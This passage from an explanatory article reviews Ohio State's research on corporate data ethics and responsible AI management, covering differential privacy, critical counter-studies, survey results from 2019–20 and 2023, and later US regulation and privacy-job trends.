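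Companies also differed in whether they reviewed only their own projects. Interviewee 21 thought companies should hold suppliers and business partners to the same standards, since one careless partner could ruin the reputation of everyone involved.

### Technical tools

Most interviewees were managers, so they had less to say about the technical side of data ethics. Almost all of them mentioned privacy and anonymisation. A simple method is to refuse to publish results about very small groups, and one company drew the line at five people. A stronger method is differential privacy, which adds random noise to the results of an analysis. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ only in one person's records, $M$ the analysis with noise added, and $S$ any set of possible results. The analysis is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

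$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

for every such pair of data sets and every $S$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, for example, including someone's records can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so the result reveals very little about that person.

Hirsch and colleagues call differential privacy the de facto standard of the time, although Interviewee 5 said that companies outside the largest technology firms used it much less. Differential privacy also doesn't make the purpose of an analysis acceptable. Interviewee 19 pointed out that a company could use it while working out which data points suggest that someone is gay.

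Companies were only beginning to use technical methods for fairness. Interviewee 2's company labelled data sets low, medium or high according to how much they might contribute to bias, and the label determined who had to approve their purchase or use. Explaining models was harder. Interviewee 12 said people could easily understand advertisements based on their past purchases, but a model with thousands of inputs might be impossible to explain. Interviewee 5 thought companies focused too much on explaining models and should also plan for what to do when one fails.

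Audits can reveal problems that nobody would notice from a description of the project. Interviewee 6's company tested its models for hidden bias and for accuracy, and demanded more accuracy in fraud detection than in marketing. An audit of the lender's model could show whether it cut limits more often for one race or sex than another. The committee would still have to decide how large a difference to accept.

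### Data projects for the public good

Some companies also used analytics for projects that brought them no direct profit, such as analysing location data to help plan evacuations, track infectious diseases or relieve traffic congestion. In March 2017 Facebook began scanning users' activity for signs that they might be suicidal. It sent some of them information about support and in some cases notified the emergency services. The programme may save lives, but it depends on inferring something very sensitive about people and can send the police to someone who is in no danger, so projects with a good purpose still need review.

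Caution also has drawbacks. Interviewee 3 said phone companies could have helped epidemiologists predict the spread of Ebola more accurately, but refused to share their data for fear of violating people's privacy.

Companies had mixed motives for such projects, as they did for data ethics generally. Interviewee 9 mentioned the projects in public whenever possible because they helped the company's reputation. Hirsch and colleagues found that companies more often kept them going because the chief executive cared about them. Interviewee 2 credited a strong chief executive, an even stronger general counsel and a company philosophy of doing the right thing, which had since changed.

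## How was the report received, and what has happened since?

Most of the early attention came from Ohio State or from organisations that had helped with the research. In October 2020 the university ran five webinars under the name Business Data Ethics Month. The Program on Data and Governance's *Emerging Trends in Corporate Data Ethics* (2020) lists US Senator Chris Coons as the keynote speaker at the first, where the authors presented their findings. The other four covered ethical frameworks, management, technical tools and the regulation of algorithms, according to the Translational Data Analytics Institute's *Business Data Ethics Webinar Series*.

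Eleven weeks later Coons introduced the Algorithmic Fairness Act. According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Sen. Coons introduces legislation to ensure consumers are treated fairly by algorithms* (2020), the bill would have directed the FTC to stop companies from acting on unfair algorithmic decisions about who gets opportunities such as jobs, loans and housing. Companies would have had to keep records of how they reached each decision, tell the consumer that an algorithm was involved, and give them a chance to correct the data. Congress did not pass the bill. The timing is not evidence that the report influenced Coons, because his announcement doesn't mention it and a senator who agrees to open a series on data ethics is probably interested in the subject already.

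Hirsch had also spoken about data ethics to a Wisconsin state committee on data privacy and security. The Program on Data and Governance's *2020 Highlights* (2021) dates that talk to April 2020, about six months before the report came out.

In February 2021 the Future of Privacy Forum (2021) gave the study an honourable mention in its Privacy Papers for Policymakers awards, which recognise research that could help legislators and regulators. Academics, advocates and industry privacy professionals from the forum's advisory board chose the six winning papers. The Program on Data and Governance's *2021 Highlights* (2021) calls the honourable mention an award.

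The forum honoured the study under a different subtitle, *Governance Transformations for the Era of Advanced Analytics and AI*, which Ohio State University had also used when it announced the report in September 2020. The Translational Data Analytics Institute's *TDAI faculty recognized for privacy paper* (2021) quotes an executive summary that mentions the survey, so the forum evidently honoured a version of the full report, not the 2019 paper.

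The Future of Privacy Forum had sent the survey to its members, so its praise is not an independent endorsement. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership also distributed the survey, so its later publication of an essay by Hirsch, the lead author, is not an independent endorsement either. The essay summarizes the research, and the centre added a disclaimer that the views were not necessarily its own.

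Press coverage was friendly but sparse. Forbes interviewed Hirsch in July 2020, before the report existed. On the CyberWire podcast in January 2021, the host asked whether algorithms need something like the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. "We absolutely need that," Hirsch answered, and called for rules that separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of data. Co-host Ben Yelin was sympathetic but took almost the opposite lesson from the research, saying after the interview that because Congress moves so slowly, "our best hope is the private sector."

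A web search for the title returned pages from Ohio State, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, the publisher and libraries, but no independent critical review and no sign that a regulator has relied on the report. A single search can easily miss citations in academic articles, so other scholars may well have used it.

### Two more critical studies

Two other 2020 studies on similar topics were more critical of companies. Both came out before the Ohio State report, so neither is a response to it.

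Moss and Metcalf call the Silicon Valley staff they studied "ethics owners". An earlier article from the same project, *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019), drew on fieldwork and 17 interviews. Its findings agree with Ohio State's in several ways. Nearly all the interviewees said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. They struggled to say where in the company ethics belonged, and one remarked that ethics never makes money but can save a lot of it.

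The Ohio State study concentrates on the people who review projects. Metcalf and colleagues also looked at what companies reward other employees for. At nearly every meeting of ethics owners they attended, someone raised the problem of getting ethics into annual performance reviews. One ethics owner said that companies reward employees for revenue, product launches and clicks. If a lender like CompuCredit paid its analysts a bonus for reducing defaults, an analyst who removed marriage counselling from the scoring model might earn a smaller bonus, even if the company had a good ethics committee.

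Moss and Metcalf also note that ethics owners have information about users but little about anyone else their companies' products affect. This may help explain why the companies in Ohio State's survey paid so little attention to displaced workers. A cab driver who loses work to driverless cars, for example, doesn't appear in the carmaker's customer data. Ethics owners also find it easier to argue for limiting a harm than for a change that would benefit people. In *The Ethics Owners*, a summary of the study, Fancy (2021) describes another obstacle, the assumption in Silicon Valley that the market determines which ethical practices a company can adopt.

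Taylor and Dencik's *Constructing commercial data ethics* is more suspicious of companies' intentions. The nine European interviewees were the last part of its evidence. The authors had also observed companies and public events between 2014 and 2019, as part of wider research that included about 200 formal and informal interviews.

Taylor and Dencik argue that companies often use ethics to delay regulation. They cite the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI. He said the group spent months identifying uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and that industry members then insisted on removing the words "red lines" from the document. Javier Ruiz of the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, also thought much of the debate about data ethics was really about how to avoid regulation.

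Metzinger and Ruiz are critics describing other people's motives, so their accounts alone would be fairly weak evidence. But a consultant who advised companies, interviewed for the Ohio State report, also listed preventing regulation among the companies' aims. The two studies differ more over how to interpret this aim. Hirsch and colleagues treat it as one of several ordinary business reasons to protect people, while Taylor and Dencik see it as a reason to doubt that the protection will be substantial.

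They also distinguish between the ethics of an employee's work and the ethics of the whole business. An engineer at a company that sells policing software can follow every privacy guideline while the software helps police discriminate. In the CompuCredit case, an ethics committee might have asked whether to count visits to a marriage counsellor, but it would have been much less likely to ask whether the company should earn fees from people already in financial trouble. According to Taylor and Dencik, Facebook's ethics review in 2016–17 treated the company's labour practices as out of scope.

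Outside advisers can raise such questions if they are free to speak. The members of an independent panel at DeepMind Health, part of Google's parent company, Alphabet, signed no confidentiality agreements and could hire their own researchers. They publicly doubted whether DeepMind Health could keep Alphabet from profiting from patients' data. The panel no longer existed by the end of 2018. In the Ohio State study, by contrast, Interviewee 10's company required its outside advisers to sign confidentiality agreements.

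Taylor and Dencik also note that many academics who criticise technology companies work in a field those companies help to fund. The Ohio State study, which received a gift from Facebook, is part of that field. Nothing suggests that Facebook shaped the findings, but a sponsor is likely to be more comfortable with research on how companies manage ethical risks than with research on whether their business is ethical at all.

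### The 2023 survey

Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz ran their follow-up survey from February to July 2023, with funding from Cisco. By then companies had begun to call this work "responsible AI management". The International Association of Privacy Professionals emailed the questionnaire to 35,000 people in the United States. As with the earlier survey, the Future of Privacy Forum, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership and the Information Accountability Foundation sent it to their members. The researchers also recruited people through LinkedIn.

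The survey received 75 usable responses, about two for every thousand emails the privacy association sent. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that companies with weak programmes may have been less inclined to answer, which would make the results too optimistic. Almost 45% of respondents worked in information technology, compared with 13% in technology and telecommunications in a survey of privacy professionals that used a similar mailing list. So although the sample is bigger than the one from 2019–20, it is probably not much more representative.

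The researchers chose 14 activities from the literature and asked which ones each company carried out:

| Activity | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Tracking law and policy on AI | 94% |
| Identifying how its AI might harm customers or others | 69% |
| Making a specific person responsible | 60% |
| Making a specific unit responsible | 60% |
| Adopting AI ethics principles | 59% |
| Setting up an internal committee | 56% |
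| Setting internal policies | 53% |
| Using differential privacy | 52% |
| Reviewing suppliers' and partners' practices | 39% |
| Training employees | 37% |
| Requiring suppliers or partners to follow its rules | 27% |
| Measuring its own performance | 25% |
| Measuring employees' performance | 19% |
| Setting up an external advisory board | 13% |

Companies were much more likely to have principles and committees than to check whether these had any effect. Only 19% considered responsible AI when evaluating employees or setting their pay, so the problem that ethics owners had raised in 2019 was still common. The figure for differential privacy looks high for such a specialised technique, and some respondents may have had simpler kinds of anonymisation in mind.

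Most programmes were immature. Only 10% of respondents called theirs well established, while 36% said it was developing, 41% said it was just getting started, and 14% said it didn't exist yet. Nearly two-thirds said their company made ethical judgments ad hoc instead of systematically. Larger companies were no more systematic than smaller ones. The sample's bias strengthens the finding that most programmes were immature, because companies that didn't respond were probably even less organised.

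The bias has the opposite effect on the claim that these programmes create value. Everyone who answered that question reported at least a little value, including people who had said their company had no programme. The latter may have been thinking of informal efforts, or of what a programme would be worth. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are subjective estimates and that nobody compared the value with the cost.

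Ohio State also runs the Ohio Data Ethics Working Group, which aims to identify and adopt good practice. The Program on Data and Governance's *Partnering with the Ohio Data Ethics Working Group* lists the group's members as Bread Financial, Nationwide Mutual Insurance, Intel and the university, and says the group takes no positions on public policy.

### Did the expected regulation arrive?

Almost 70% of respondents to the original survey expected new state regulation of big data analytics within five years, and almost half expected federal regulation. The five years ended around January 2025.

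The forecast of more state regulation was right, though it didn't take much foresight, because California had already passed a privacy law. That law took effect in January 2020, just as the survey closed, and was then the only comprehensive one in the country. By 2025 more than 20 states had such laws, according to a count cited in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (Yener, Hassan and Bashir, 2026). Privacy laws are not quite what the researchers had asked about, but some states also regulated AI directly. Colorado, for example, passed a law in May 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, although it was not due to take effect until 2026.

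The forecast of federal regulation was much less accurate. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, but it mostly gave instructions to federal agencies, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress passed no general law on how companies may use AI during those five years. Whether the order counts as federal regulation is debatable, but no lasting national framework emerged.

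So companies that practised data ethics in the hope of preventing state regulation did not succeed. By 2023 they seem to have been less hopeful, since respondents to the second survey said their programmes helped more with preparing for regulation than with reducing the chance of it. That is to be expected once new laws look inevitable. It also weakens the objection that companies use ethics mainly to keep regulation away, at least for the companies that answered.

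In the preface to the 2024 book, Hirsch and colleagues welcome the new laws and note that some require impact assessments, audits or consultation with the people affected. Practices that went beyond compliance in 2019 were therefore becoming legally required. But the laws leave many "should we" questions open. Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, covered discrimination against groups such as races and sexes. A lender would still have had to decide for itself whether to penalise visits to a marriage counsellor, unless doing so hurt one of those groups more than others.

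### Who does the work now?

Privacy staff still do much of the work on data ethics. In the original survey, 32% of companies gave a privacy officer primary responsibility for the ethical risks of analytics. In 2023, about 60% of companies involved someone with privacy expertise, while roughly 40% involved people from ethics and risk, and a similar share involved people from data analysis. Companies could name several people in 2023, so the figures don't show that privacy offices' share of the work grew. Privacy organisations also distributed both surveys, as Hirsch and colleagues point out for the second one.

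Job advertisements offer evidence that doesn't depend on who answers a questionnaire. Yener and colleagues collected 1,143 US postings for privacy jobs from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025, and 51% contained the words "artificial intelligence". Some employers had added AI to an existing role, as in "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance".

An advertisement may mention AI only to describe the company's products, not because the job involves governing it. Only 68 job titles, about 6%, included "AI". When the researchers used software to sort the postings into 18 themes, the two mainly about AI, risk monitoring and legal governance, together covered 5.6% of postings. AI had therefore become a common part of privacy work by 2025, but was the main subject of only a small share of privacy jobs.

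Surveys that Yener and colleagues cite suggest wider involvement. In 2024 the International Association of Privacy Professionals found that 55% of privacy teams were directly responsible for AI governance, and that 69% of chief privacy officers had some duty to oversee AI. In a 2025 survey, 77% of respondents reported active work on AI governance. These percentages are consistent with the advertisements, but they are probably too high because members of a privacy association are more likely to work at companies where privacy staff are influential.

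It is less clear that specialist ethics officers became more common. Hirsch and colleagues write that more than a quarter of responding companies in 2023 had created a post such as AI ethics officer or responsible AI officer. But the percentages fit 10 companies out of 36, and the question was about the people a company had assigned to the work. Only 60% of companies had assigned anyone. If only those companies answered, the share of all respondents is about 17%. In 2019–20, 17.2% of companies had a chief data ethics officer. The two figures match partly by luck, since the questions covered different titles and the samples were small, but they give no reason to think these posts had become much more common.

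The 2025 job advertisements can't settle this. None of the 22 groups of job titles was for data ethics, but the researchers searched for privacy jobs, so they would have missed most openings for a data ethics officer or a separate AI governance team.

Internal committees probably became more common. In the original survey, a third of companies used formal review by a committee or similar body to identify ethical risks. By 2023, 56% had a committee to decide what responsible use of AI meant. The wording changed between the surveys, so the size of the increase is uncertain. External advisory boards stayed rare, at 11% in the original survey and 13% in 2023.

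Hirsch and colleagues had also expected data ethics to move from compliance to strategy. The second survey gives this some support, since about 42% of the companies that named someone responsible for the work included a senior executive. The job advertisements give it less support, since their two largest themes, security compliance and health care privacy compliance, together made up 38% of postings. Privacy jobs are bound to involve a lot of compliance, but many companies have also assigned AI governance to people in those jobs.
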